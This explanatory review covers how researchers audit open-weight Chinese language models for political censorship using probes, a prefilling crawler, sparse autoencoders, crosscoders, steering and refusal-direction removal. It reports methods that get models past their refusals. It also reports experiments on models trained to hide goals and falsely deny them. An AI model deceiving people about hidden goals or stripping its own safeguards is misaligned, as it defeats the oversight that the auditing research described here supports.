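Self-report is a weak baseline for censored models, though. Casademunt and colleagues found that both of their models judged an answer much more accurately when it appeared to be someone else's. A fair comparison with the probe would show the same Qwen3.5 model its own answers as if someone else had written them, and would include the 81% to 92% of answers that Hollinsworth and colleagues set aside. To check facts about Tiananmen, an auditor can also just use an uncensored model or a history book. A probe would be more valuable for checking many answers with little compute,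 or for a subject with no trustworthy public record.

Another experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues gives better evidence that their probes detect something beyond the text. They trained a Qwen model to recommend a fictional cloud company to business customers and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with free users. One line in the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, identified the type of user. The axial probe separated the false denials to business customers from honest answers almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997). It was much less likely to flag the same kind of denial to free users (0.745), for whom the denial was arguably true.

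The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, one that "believes" it has no hidden goal. A censored model might likewise treat the government's account as true when a user writes in Chinese. A probe for knowing falsehoods could then miss an answer that it would flag in English. This is untested because the 90 questions are in English.

### Falsehood, intent or topic?

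A probe that flags a state-aligned answer about Tiananmen could be detecting the false statement, an intention to mislead, the sensitive topic or the official tone. These usually occur together in such answers, so finding out which one the probe detects requires test answers that have one without the others.

| Test answer | What a probe that flags it detects |
|---|---|
| A false sentence about whales that the user asked for | Falsehood |
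| A misleading answer about a product that contains only true statements | Intent to mislead |
| An accurate account of Tiananmen | Sensitive topic |
| An accurate account of China's railways in the style of an official statement | Official tone |

Existing results cover only part of this. Casademunt and colleagues' probe flagged many accurate answers on sensitive topics in Qwen3-32B, so it fails the third test on that model. Hollinsworth and colleagues' axial probe passes that test in the larger models, at least on the few questions that produced truthful answers. Neither group ran the railway test. The extreme answers that Hollinsworth and colleagues selected probably had an unusually official tone.

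The most useful control compares truthful and false answers to the same question, so the question's topic and wording can't explain a difference in the probe's score. An auditor would collect both kinds of answer by asking each question many times, measure the AUROC within each question, and average the results across questions. Qwen3-32B would be a good model to start with, since it often gives both kinds. Having the model rewrite each truthful answer in an official tone, and each false one in a neutral tone, would control for style as well.

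This control works only for questions that the model sometimes answers correctly. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' test, with each model they used, at least 68 of the 90 questions produced no answer that counted as truthful. On those questions a model may have learned only the government's version. It would then repeat a falsehood without any internal sign of one, and a probe for knowing falsehoods would correctly not flag it. The auditor would have to check the answer against an outside source to find the error.

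## Can suppression be found when the topic is not known in advance?

Every probe and direction described so far started from a list of sensitive questions on topics chosen in advance, including those from Frank and from Casademunt and colleagues. This is circular if the aim is to discover suppressed topics, because a researcher has to suspect a topic before building a test for it. If Qwen3-8B also suppressed questions about some industrial accident, researchers would not think to ask about it, and a probe trained on questions about Tiananmen might not react to those questions.

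Researchers have tried two ways to find suppression without knowing the topic in advance. One is to make the model produce the list of topics itself. The other is to break its hidden states into thousands of features without using a topic list, then look for features that affect its answers.

### Getting the list from the model

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a program that collects refused topics the way a web crawler collects pages, using each one to find related ones. The program uses prefilling, which means writing the first few words of the model's reply or reasoning and letting the model continue. If those words introduce a list of forbidden subjects, the model tends to complete the list, even if it wouldn't have given one when asked.

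The crawl starts from the phrase "a sensitive topic". In each round, the program prompts the model with a randomly chosen term from its collection, keeps the first ten terms the model lists, and drops near-duplicates. It then asks the model to write six requests for help related to each new term, and sends those requests back to the model. If the model refuses to write or answer at least half of them, the term counts as refused and can seed later rounds.

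This second step is essential because the list only supplies guesses to test. A model that has to continue a list of forbidden subjects will write plausible ones whether or not it refuses them.

Rager and colleagues measured how much the crawler misses by running it on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose published safety training data covers 36 topics. In their abstract, they report that the crawler found 31 topics within 1,000 prompts, but their breakdown by category adds up to 30, which matches the 83% they report elsewhere. Asking Tulu for a list found 28 with fewer prompts.

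Most of the six topics that the crawler missed were kinds of request, such as sharing a dream or asking for a recommendation. Missing kinds of request is a weakness for political audits, because Liu and colleagues found that refusals depend partly on whether a request involves organising people. Three of their models could also distinguish criticism from mobilisation, correctly classifying 95.2% of political criticism as not mobilising anyone.

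The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. It found refusals on human rights, protests, the Chinese political system, censorship and the COVID-19 pandemic, among other subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Repeatedly asking the model for a list without prefilling did not uncover these. Llama-3.3-70B answered questions on the same subjects, so the refusals most likely came from DeepSeek's fine-tuning.

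Rager and colleagues also noticed the empty reasoning that Cyberey and Evans call thought suppression. In a sample of 300 responses, half of them refusals, 96% of the refusals had empty reasoning. But only 60% of the responses with empty reasoning were refusals, so about 96 of the 150 non-refusals had it too. Some of those were short, harmless answers, and others were long answers that repeated the Party's position. Empty reasoning is therefore a poor test for refusal, but it could be an easy way to find suspicious answers without a list of topics, including state-aligned answers that a refusal test would miss.

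Forcing the reasoning to be empty made the model refuse only 3 of 100 harmless questions, so empty reasoning rarely causes a refusal by itself. Rager and colleagues still conclude that it makes refusal more likely. They measured how much higher the model scored "Sorry" than "Okay" as its next word, and report that this gap was 3.43 times as large when the reasoning was empty. That supports their conclusion only if the gap was positive to begin with, and they don't report its sign. On harmless questions it could easily be negative, and a change from −1 to −3.43 would make "Sorry" less likely.

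### A model sold as uncensored

Perplexity, an AI search company, fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-70B to remove its political censorship and released the result as R1-1776. The company had tested it on a fixed set of questions and found no censorship. When Rager and colleagues crawled a compressed copy, it refused to discuss ten clusters of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, though the uncompressed model refused none of them.

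The compressed copy was quantised, a common way to save memory, so it stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. Rager and colleagues don't establish why this brought the refusals back, but rounding is a plausible reason. Suppose fine-tuning changed a weight from 0.501 to 0.504, and the compressed format allows only values 0.01 apart. Both weights round to 0.50, so compression would erase the change. If Perplexity's fine-tuning consisted mostly of small changes like this, compression could undo much of it.

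One of Perplexity's engineers confirmed that its own service ran the compressed version, and the company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The mistake was to test a different copy from the one people used. The crawler wasn't strictly necessary to find the problem, since the compressed model refused a plain request to explain Tiananmen Square.

The crawler itself has a larger limitation, which is that it looks only for refusals. Qwen3.5-9B openly refused almost nothing in Frank's Chinese-language tests and slanted its answers instead, so a crawl of that model might report very little. A fact check by an uncensored model could replace the refusal test. It would also catch deflections and false answers, but only on topics where the checker has reliable information.

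### Breaking a hidden state into features

The alternative is to start from the hidden states. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how active that feature is on the current token. The autoencoder learns both by reproducing millions of hidden states as accurately as possible, with only a limited number of features active at a time.

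Suppose hidden states have two dimensions and the dictionary contains three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The state (3, 4) equals 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), and also 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The limit on active features favours the second description, which uses one feature instead of two. If the states that lie along (0.6, 0.8) all come from text about protests, a researcher can label that feature "protests".

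Training the autoencoder doesn't require a list of topics, but choosing which features to study may. *Qwen-Scope*, a 2026 release of ready-made dictionaries by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes two ways to choose. The contrastive method compares average feature activity between examples that have some property and examples that lack it, so researchers must specify the property in advance. Only the other method, automatic interpretation, can find a topic that nobody suspected, because it starts from the features. It collects the passages on which each feature is most active and has a language model describe what they have in common.

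### Features that echoed the question

Casademunt and colleagues learned very little when they used sparse autoencoders on censored topics. They wanted to recover withheld facts about topics they already knew, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether features can reveal an unknown topic. But it does show how hard it is to learn anything from features beyond what is already in the prompt.

They trained an autoencoder with about 65,000 features on 500 million tokens of ordinary web text and chat. They labelled the features with passages from a separate collection of text, after removing passages that contained keywords about sensitive Chinese topics. Without this step, a feature might be labelled with a passage about the Goddess of Democracy, the statue that students built in Tiananmen Square. An auditor would then learn about the statue from the passage, without learning whether the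 model knows about it.

For each question, they recorded which features were active at the start of the model's reply, where they had inserted a restatement of the question. They ranked the features with this score:

score = (average activity here − usual activity) × log(1/d)

Here d is the share of ordinary tokens on which the feature is active. The logarithm gives more weight to rare features. For the same extra activity, a feature active on one token in 10,000 scores four times as high as one active on one token in ten.

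Most of the features Casademunt and colleagues found were tied to the words that activated them, so they gave the auditor little information beyond what was already in the question. A few seemed more informative. For a question about how Falun Gong practitioners abroad organise protests and awareness campaigns, one active feature concerned handing out leaflets, which practitioners often do. But leaflets are an obvious association with awareness campaigns, so even this example is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. The researchers don't rule out that the method could work on future models.

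### Ready-made dictionaries

An auditor no longer has to train an autoencoder for every model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides autoencoders for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with separate ones for each layer. Those for Qwen3-8B have about 65,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time. In one demonstration, the Qwen team found a feature for Chinese-language text that was active when a model switched to Chinese while answering in English. Suppressing the feature kept the answer in English. The other main applications deal with problems such as toxic text and endless repetition, and none deals with political censorship.

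Six of the seven models are base models. This limits how useful their dictionaries are here, because Frank's evidence suggests that post-training adds the suppression policy. A dictionary learned from a base model may have a feature for Tiananmen but none for suppressing the topic. The seventh model, Qwen3.5-27B, would be the natural place to start because its dictionaries come from the post-trained model.

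*The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), a study of a related subject, suggests what to expect. It trained autoencoders on a language model's hidden states for partisan American tweets. Of the ten features that best predicted a tweet's party, five represented recognisable political content and were active almost exclusively on one party's tweets. The other five were harder to interpret. The first version of the dictionary was not sparse, with more than 27,000 of its 32,768 features active on an average hidden state. The study also needed tweets already labelled by party to pick out its political features.

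*The Culture Within* (2026) looked at whether models follow a cultural norm that contradicts what they have learned about a country. One feature in a Qwen model was active in 60% of cases where the prompt gave a contradictory norm and 0.2% of cases where it gave no evidence. But switching such features on or off changed the answers far less than the features' predictive power would suggest. In Llama and Gemma, the relevant information was spread over many directions, and the autoencoders lost part of it. A search for a political feature could fail in the same ways, because the feature might predict suppression without controlling it, or the relevant information might never appear as a single feature.

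### Comparing two models at once

A dictionary with 65,000 features is far too large for an auditor to read through. The auditor can narrow the search by looking for features that one model has and another lacks. A crosscoder does this by training a single dictionary on the hidden states of two models reading the same text. Each feature has one activity level but two directions, one for rebuilding each model's hidden state.

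If a feature's direction has length 9 in model A and length 1 in model B, then 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of its total length belongs to A, so researchers would normally treat it as mostly exclusive to A. A feature with equal lengths in both models has a share of 50% and counts as shared.

An ordinary crosscoder is biased towards learning shared features because it is trained to minimise the sum of the two models' reconstruction errors with a limited dictionary. Suppose one feature would reduce the error by 4 in each model, while another would reduce it by 6 in model A and not at all in model B. Training favours the shared feature because it reduces the total error by 8 rather than 6, even though the exclusive feature would reduce model A's error more.

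Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reduced this bias by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. In their dedicated-feature crosscoder, the features in set A can rebuild only model A's hidden states, those in set B can rebuild only model B's, and those in set S are shared. Training minimises this loss:

L = Σ ( ‖x_A − Σ_{i∈A∪S} f_i a_i‖² + ‖x_B − Σ_{i∈B∪S} f_i b_i‖² ) + αL_aux

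The outer sum runs over the training text. x_A and x_B are the two models' hidden states, f_i is the activity of feature i, and a_i and b_i are its directions in the two models. The first squared term is the error in rebuilding model A's hidden state from its own features and the shared ones, and the second is the same error for model B. The last term, with α set to 0.03, brings back into use features that have stopped responding.

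Features in set A don't affect model B's error, so training doesn't push them to be useful to both models. The dictionary in the main experiments had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model and 90% shared.

The two models also split text into tokens differently. One might treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken extended the shorter piece until the text matched, then paired the hidden states of the last token on each side. This worked for more than 99% of a sample of 1,000 texts.

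They checked that the shared features correspond by using them to translate a direction between models. They took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user, found the ten shared features closest to it, and built a direction in Qwen from the same ten features. Steering along it made Qwen flatter the user too. Frank lacked this kind of mapping and moved a political direction from Qwen to GLM unchanged.

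### What the comparison found

Jiralerspong and Bricken first compared Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Qwen's reserved features included one they call Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen. Adding the feature produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Llama's reserved features included one for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is superior to other countries and has a special role in the world. Adding it turned a balanced answer about America into a boastful one.

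They steered with each of these features at a range of strengths on 30 prompts, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers from 1 to 5. Adding the CCP feature to Qwen steadily raised the rating for agreement with the Chinese government, and subtracting it lowered the rating, while the answers stayed coherent. The same steering had almost no effect on Llama. The American feature raised the corresponding rating in Llama and left Qwen's unchanged.

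These tests show that the CCP feature affects how Qwen answers, but not that subtracting it restores the facts. Claude rated the American answers for accuracy, but it rated the Chinese ones only for political alignment and coherence. A fluent answer with the wrong facts could therefore get the best score on both, and Qwen3-8B has given many such answers after ablation. On the alignment scale, a smooth refusal scores 3 and open propaganda scores 5, so an average that falls from 3 to 2 could mean fewer refusals, less propaganda or both.

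The researchers trained the new crosscoder on this pair of models five times: three times with 5% of the features reserved for each model, once with 3%, and once with 1%. They also trained one standard crosscoder for comparison.

| Feature | Runs that found it (of 5) | Standard crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment (Qwen) | 5 | Found |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | 4 | Not found |
| China's overseas lending (Qwen) | 3 | Not found |
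| Hong Kong's status (Qwen) | 2 | Not found |
| Taiwan's status (Qwen) | 2 | Not found |
| Falun Gong (Qwen) | 1 | Not found |
| Origins of COVID-19 (Qwen) | 1 | Not found |
| South China Sea (Qwen) | 1 | Not found |

*From Jiralerspong and Bricken.*

The standard crosscoder found a CCP feature, but it ranked 1,898th by exclusivity, so an auditor who read the top thousand would have missed it. Finding the narrower features depended heavily on chance. Only one of the three runs with 5% reserved found a Falun Gong feature. If that rate is typical, an auditor who trained three crosscoders would still miss it about 30% of the time, since (2/3)³ is roughly 0.3.

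Even the five out of five for CCP alignment depends on counting loosely similar features as the same one. Claude described the feature in one run as terms about Chinese human rights issues and the persecution of activists, and in another as authoritarian governments in general, particularly communist ones. Neither description mentions agreeing with the Chinese government. The feature is named for the effect of steering, but the text that activates it is largely about repression. It may therefore be a topic feature, like Frank's political direction, that post-training has connected to a censored style of answer.

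The second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found another CCP feature in the DeepSeek model, with similar effects. This replication is useful but not fully independent, because DeepSeek built its model from a Qwen3-8B base.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers found a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they added the feature, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. When they subtracted it, the model tried to reproduce copyrighted passages that it would normally refuse to provide, but it mostly invented the text, and its answers became much less coherent. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the model was withholding text it could have recited.

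### How much of this was discovery?

The copyright feature is the best evidence that a crosscoder can find something nobody was looking for, since Jiralerspong and Bricken say they didn't know about the behaviour beforehand. They had expected the political features because of Rager and colleagues' crawl. However, the crawler might also have found the copyright behaviour in GPT-OSS-20B by questioning the model, since it had already listed intellectual property among the subjects that DeepSeek-R1-70B refused.

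Subject matter also guided the search. Qwen's reserved set contained 6,553 features, of which 5,129 were active and had a description that passed an accuracy test. That was too many to study by hand, so the researchers had Claude flag the ones that might relate to harmful content. Its instructions listed kinds of harm to consider, including "Censorship or information filtering". Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's features and 351 of Llama's.

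This filter works better for finding political censorship than for finding an unknown restriction. Suppose a company trained a model to hide a fault in one of its products. The relevant feature might be active on ordinary text about that product, and Claude would have no reason to flag it. The feature might not even exist if the product was rare in the training text, a general mixture of web pages and chat.

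Most of the features that Claude flagged had nothing to do with politics. The largest groups concerned violence, hacking and sexual content, and many had a near-duplicate in the other model's reserved set. For example, both reserved sets had features for hacking instructions, and both models refuse such requests in similar ways. The crosscoder had misclassified these shared features as specific to one model.

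Jiralerspong and Bricken's separate test of exclusivity doesn't solve this. They learned a direct linear mapping between the two models, used it to translate features from one to the other, and steered each model with its own version. Claude rated how similar the effects were, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. All the political features got the maximum score of 5, but so did features for leap years, hiking trails and installing software on Ubuntu. In one example, a Llama feature made the model write about floating islands, while the translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The feature was scored as highly exclusive, although Qwen presumably also represents islands. A score of 5 can mean that the translation failed, so it can't identify which features cause a difference in behaviour.

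The choice of comparison model also matters. If an auditor compared Qwen with another model that suppresses the same topics similarly, the crosscoder could correctly learn a shared feature for the suppression, and a search of the exclusive features would miss it. Comparing a model with its own base version would be more informative, because the two differ only in what post-training changed, but Jiralerspong and Bricken say, based on preliminary experiments, that the method can struggle with this comparison.

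Neither the crawler nor the crosscoder can show that a developer intended the behaviour. Rager and colleagues say that a refusal could come from deliberate training or unintended generalisation, and that telling them apart requires the training data. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where their features came from. Llama's American exceptionalism feature could reflect the American text in its training data, and Qwen's CCP feature could partly reflect state media.

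It is also unclear how many restrictions a crosscoder misses in a real model. Jiralerspong and Bricken could count misses only in a synthetic test, where they had created the concepts. There, the new design found more of the exclusive concepts than the standard one but usually raised more false alarms. Tulu-3 would allow a more realistic test, because its 36 refusal topics are public. Researchers could compare it with a model that lacks its refusal training, label the features without seeing the list, and compare the number of topics they recover with the crawler's 30.

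## What do open weights add to an audit?

The weights help an auditor explain a suppressed answer more than they help recover the facts behind it. When Casademunt and colleagues compared ways of getting two censored Qwen3 models to give facts they suppress, the best prompts recovered as much from one model as changing its hidden states did. A little extra training recovered far more from the other model than any prompt did. But an auditor can't tell from prompts whether the suppression comes from the model or from a filter around it, or at what stage of training it appeared.

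### Recovering the same facts in different ways

Casademunt and colleagues gave each method ten attempts at each of their 90 questions. They counted a fact as recovered if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it, and as contradicted if the reverse was true. Most of the remaining facts never came up.

The methods need different kinds of access. Anyone who can send messages to a model can tell it to be truthful, or put examples of truthful answers to unrelated questions before the real question. An auditor who controls the exact text the model reads can also write the opening words of its reply, or drop the chat format so that the model continues a document. Many chat services don't offer that control.

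Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, requires either the weights or a company that sells it as a service. Steering a model or removing its refusal direction requires the weights. The fine-tuning examples used here rewarded honesty in general and were unrelated to the sensitive topics.

| Method | Access needed | Qwen3-32B: recovered | Contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: recovered | Contradicted |
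|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Messages | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Instruction to be truthful | Messages | 76.1% | 19.6% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
| Truthful examples | Messages | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| Opening words of the reply | Exact text | 77.4% | 14.7% | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Plain text completion | Exact text | 85.1% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 22.1% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | Training | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |
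| Steering towards honesty | Weights | 84.9% | 9.9% | 39.5% | 37.0% |
| Refusal direction removed | Weights | 85.7% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 38.0% |

*Share of known facts, from Casademunt and colleagues.*

In Qwen3-32B, the top four methods are within about a point of each other, which is less than the standard errors of two to three points. Two of the four need the weights. Fine-tuning looks even weaker compared with the model's reasoning mode, which recovered 74.2% of the facts with no other help.

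The strongest case for letting auditors fine-tune a model comes from results on Qwen3-VL-8B. Fine-tuning raised the share of recovered facts from about 26% to 73%, 12 points above the next best method. Since the training examples contained none of the hidden facts, Casademunt and colleagues conclude that the facts were already in the model.

That is probably right for most of the facts, but a model that had only become more critical could also guess some of them. If a question asks how a policy affected Uyghur culture, "restrictions on the language" is a reasonable guess. Asking the fine-tuned model about an invented crackdown would help test this. If it described abuses there too, some of the increase would be guesswork.

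It is also unclear how much the honesty in the training examples mattered. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also made the models more truthful, though less than fine-tuning on honest examples did. Filling the prompt with random chat answers gave much of the benefit of truthful examples. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of the best methods work by impairing the model's ability to hide information. If so, fine-tuning may partly undo the censorship training even when the examples don't teach honesty.

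An auditor also has to know which of the recovered claims to believe, and without a list of known facts, true and false claims look alike. When asked plain questions, Qwen3-VL-8B got 38% of the facts it mentioned right overall. This rose to 53% with the refusal direction removed, 57% with examples, 73% with plain text completion and 78% with fine-tuning. So a method that makes the model say more doesn't necessarily make it much more reliable.

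The white-box methods might have done better with directions computed from sensitive political questions. Frank used such a direction, as did García-Ferrero and colleagues, but Casademunt and colleagues didn't test one. Their steering direction came from the same general pairs of true statements as the probe that struggled to separate true from false answers, and their refusal direction came from harmful requests. They also tried adding random noise to the hidden states, but it helped so little that they left it out of their main results.

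### How the choice of questions affects the ranking

The 90 questions favour methods that correct false answers over methods that stop refusals, because the selection started with the questions answered least accurately and scored a refusal as 50 out of 100. A question that the model answers falsely four times (scoring 0 each time) and truthfully once (scoring 100) averages 20, so it is selected before a question that the model always refuses, which averages 50.

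As a result, Qwen3-32B refused only 6.4% of the time before any intervention, so removing a refusal direction could make little difference. Casademunt and colleagues say they could easily have chosen questions that the model always refuses. In that case, they would expect removing the direction to outperform the other methods and largely end the censorship.

This is a prediction, and Frank's results give some reason to doubt it. After ablation, Qwen3-8B stopped refusing questions about Tiananmen but described Pearl Harbor instead. Removing the direction would almost certainly win a contest scored on refusals, but we don't know whether it would win one scored on facts. That would be easy to test with a second set of 90 questions.

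### The largest models

Casademunt and colleagues also tested three much larger open-weight models, but only with the two best prompting methods.

| Model | Plain question | Truthful examples | Plain text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 92.0% | 86.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 87.4% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 67.2% | 80.5% |

*Share of known facts recovered, from Casademunt and colleagues.*

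They left out steering and fine-tuning because of the models' size. At 16 bits per weight, Qwen3.5-397B takes up nearly 800 gigabytes, compared with 64 for Qwen3-32B. Anyone may inspect published weights, but few auditors have the hardware to do so for a model that large.

White-box methods may have had little room to improve on the best prompt in DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5. GPT-4.1-mini, the uncensored model that supplied the facts, recovered 97.8% of them under the same scoring, only about six points more than the best prompt recovered from either model. The gap is 17 points in Qwen3.5-397B. Fine-tuning would be worth trying there first, because it worked well where suppression was hardest to overcome among the smaller models.

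### What only the weights allow

Open weights let an auditor separate the model's behavior from its host's by putting the same questions to a private copy and to the developer's own service. If the downloaded model answers and the service doesn't, the company is using a filter, hidden instructions or a different version of the model. If the downloaded model suppresses the topic, the restriction is in the weights, although the service may also add a filter. In Frank's results for Qwen3-8B, for example, the hosted copy had a very large censorship gap, but the downloaded copy openly refused few questions.

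Developers sometimes publish the base model too, so an auditor can compare the post-trained model with a copy from before most or all of the post-training. Qwen3.5-9B-Base completes facts that the post-trained Qwen3.5-9B suppresses, so the post-trained model's slanted answers can't be due to missing information. If an auditor had only the post-trained model, state media in the pretraining text could also explain its answers.

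Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can mislead if the two receive different kinds of text. Base models usually continue documents and post-trained models usually answer chats, and the elicitation results show that dropping the chat format weakens suppression even in a post-trained model. So the auditor should give both models the same question in both formats.

Access to token probabilities makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that in the chat format the base model gives the true completion of a sentence a probability of 0.30 and the official version 0.10, a ratio of 3. If the post-trained model gives them 0.02 and 0.40, the ratio falls to 0.05, a 60-fold shift toward the official version. A much smaller shift on matched controls would suggest that post-training targeted the topic.

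With the weights, an auditor can test what causes an answer by keeping the prompt fixed and changing one thing inside the model. A new prompt changes almost everything the model computes, so a different answer is weak evidence about the mechanism. Frank used the weights this way, subtracting growing multiples of a vector at a single layer of Qwen3-8B until the model stopped refusing prompts about Tiananmen.

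**Open weights let auditors fine-tune a model without permission.** Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models, but they decide which training data to accept and which models to offer. Casademunt and colleagues didn't need a company's permission to run the experiment that recovered 73% of the facts.

Open weights let anyone who doubts a result check it on the same model, because a downloaded file doesn't change. A hosted model can change under the same name, which is one reason the collapse of Kimi-K2's censorship gap between Frank's two screens is hard to interpret. Being able to repeat a result is especially valuable for self-published work, such as the study that traced censorship in Qwen3.5-9B to its MLP blocks.

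### What the weights leave out

The weights don't record what a developer intended. Even if post-training clearly made a model repeat the Chinese government's account of Xinjiang, the developer could have introduced that answer unintentionally by training on another model's outputs. Internal instructions and training data would be much better evidence of intent.

Access to a model's full weights doesn't give auditors a list of the topics it suppresses. Rager and colleagues' crawler missed at least five of the 36 known refusal topics in Tulu-3, and the crosscoders found some political features in only one run out of five. Auditors can report which topics they tested and how they searched for others, but they can't certify that the model suppresses nothing else.

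The downloaded file may also differ from what people use. Perplexity's supposedly uncensored model refused sensitive questions only in the compressed form that the company served. Models that other developers build from the published ones don't reliably inherit the restrictions. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model, trained on its outputs, said that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

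Casademunt and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1-70B gave false answers much less often than the original R1, so they dropped it from their study. DeepSeek had built it on Meta's uncensored Llama, which may explain the difference. Yet *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance from them. These findings are compatible, since a model trained on another's mathematics answers may pick up little of its political slant, whereas a model built from the other's weights starts with all of it. In either case, an audit of the original model doesn't cover the models derived from it.

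### How much access does an audit need?

Auditors of open-weight models already have the weights, but auditors of closed models have to negotiate access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives concrete evidence about a specific system, works regardless of the system's internal design, carries fewer risks than handing over the weights, and shows how the system behaves in practice. This last advantage matters considerably for political suppression, because people using a chatbot get the model and the filter together.

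Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue for white-box access, which allows stronger attacks, interpretability work and fine-tuning. They also want auditors to see information from outside the model, such as documentation and training data. The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest, since white-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. Both leave open how often the extra access changes a finding.

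In the best-known experiment on this question, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The result supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much the weights alone helped, because the successful teams also had the training data.

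Methods that work on planted behaviours may also fail on real ones. Sparse autoencoders had helped uncover hidden objectives, but on censored topics they mostly returned features tied to words in the question. Having the model write the user's next message, a black-box method, had exposed secrets in earlier audits, but in the censored Qwen models it recovered only 53.6% and 18.4% of the facts, fewer than plain questions did. Casademunt and colleagues warn that a planted behaviour can be narrow and easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the method under test.

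Their own comparison is therefore more relevant here, and its results differ by model. Without the weights, an auditor of Qwen3-32B would have found nearly everything that a white-box auditor found. An auditor of Qwen3-VL-8B would have recovered 61% of the facts by plain text completion instead of 73%, and about 50% if the service accepted only chat messages. In each case, the auditor would still have discovered that the model was hiding something.

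### What government evaluators did with the weights

CAISI has published the most prominent official tests of Chinese models. In September 2025, it reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

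TechRepublic adds that the censorship appears to be built into the model, because the weights run locally. Running the model locally rules out the developer's filter as the cause, but not a slant learned from the pretraining text.

When CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, its Chinese answers agreed with Party talking points about as often as those of DeepSeek-R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had expanded its question set by then, so these scores aren't comparable with those from September.

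Both findings come from reading the models' answers. Looking inside the models could have changed the explanation for the percentages, though not the percentages themselves. Where the developer had published a base model, a comparison with it might have shown whether the slant came from post-training.

CAISI's 2026 evaluations use downloaded weights more carefully, though for other purposes. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran Zhipu's model on its own cloud servers and never queried the developer's service. CAISI warns that tests of the service could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

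CAISI also chose the compressed 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, because the developer seems to serve that version. It then reproduced two of the developer's published benchmark scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. A censorship audit could take both precautions, and testing the served version would have caught the problem with Perplexity's model.

The GLM-5.2 assessment didn't test for political censorship, and CAISI (2026) reported no censorship results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it also ran on its own hardware. CAISI's joint study with Britain's AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), concentrated on hacking skills. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI noted that people who run open weights can remove a model's refusals, but it tested no model altered in this way. The weights gave CAISI control over what it was testing,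 but it has not reported using them to find out why a model answers as it does.

### Auditing one suspected topic

Suppose an auditor suspects that an open-weight model suppresses the case of Liu Xiaobo, whom China detained in late 2008 for his part in Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms. The auditor starts with the steps that take the least work, since an early result can make the later ones unnecessary.

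1. **Fix the model.** The auditor downloads the weights and records a checksum, a short code that would almost certainly change if anything in the file did. The record also includes the numerical precision and the settings for generating text. Reproducing a published benchmark score shows that the model is running properly. From here on, any suppression belongs to this file and not to a host.

2. **Measure the behaviour.** The auditor writes 30 questions about Liu and two sets of controls. One set concerns Václav Havel, whom Czechoslovakia imprisoned in 1979, and the other concerns Mo Yan, a Chinese novelist and Nobel laureate whom the state celebrates. The model answers each question ten times in English and in Chinese, with its reasoning on and off where possible, and a person checks the facts. Suppose the model is usually accurate on 2 of the questions about Liu, 28 about Havel and 27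 about Mo. That would establish a gap specific to something about Liu, because neither dissidents in general nor China in general explains it. Repeated answers to one question tend to resemble each other, so the sample is closer to 30 than to 300. If there is no gap, the audit of this topic can stop here.

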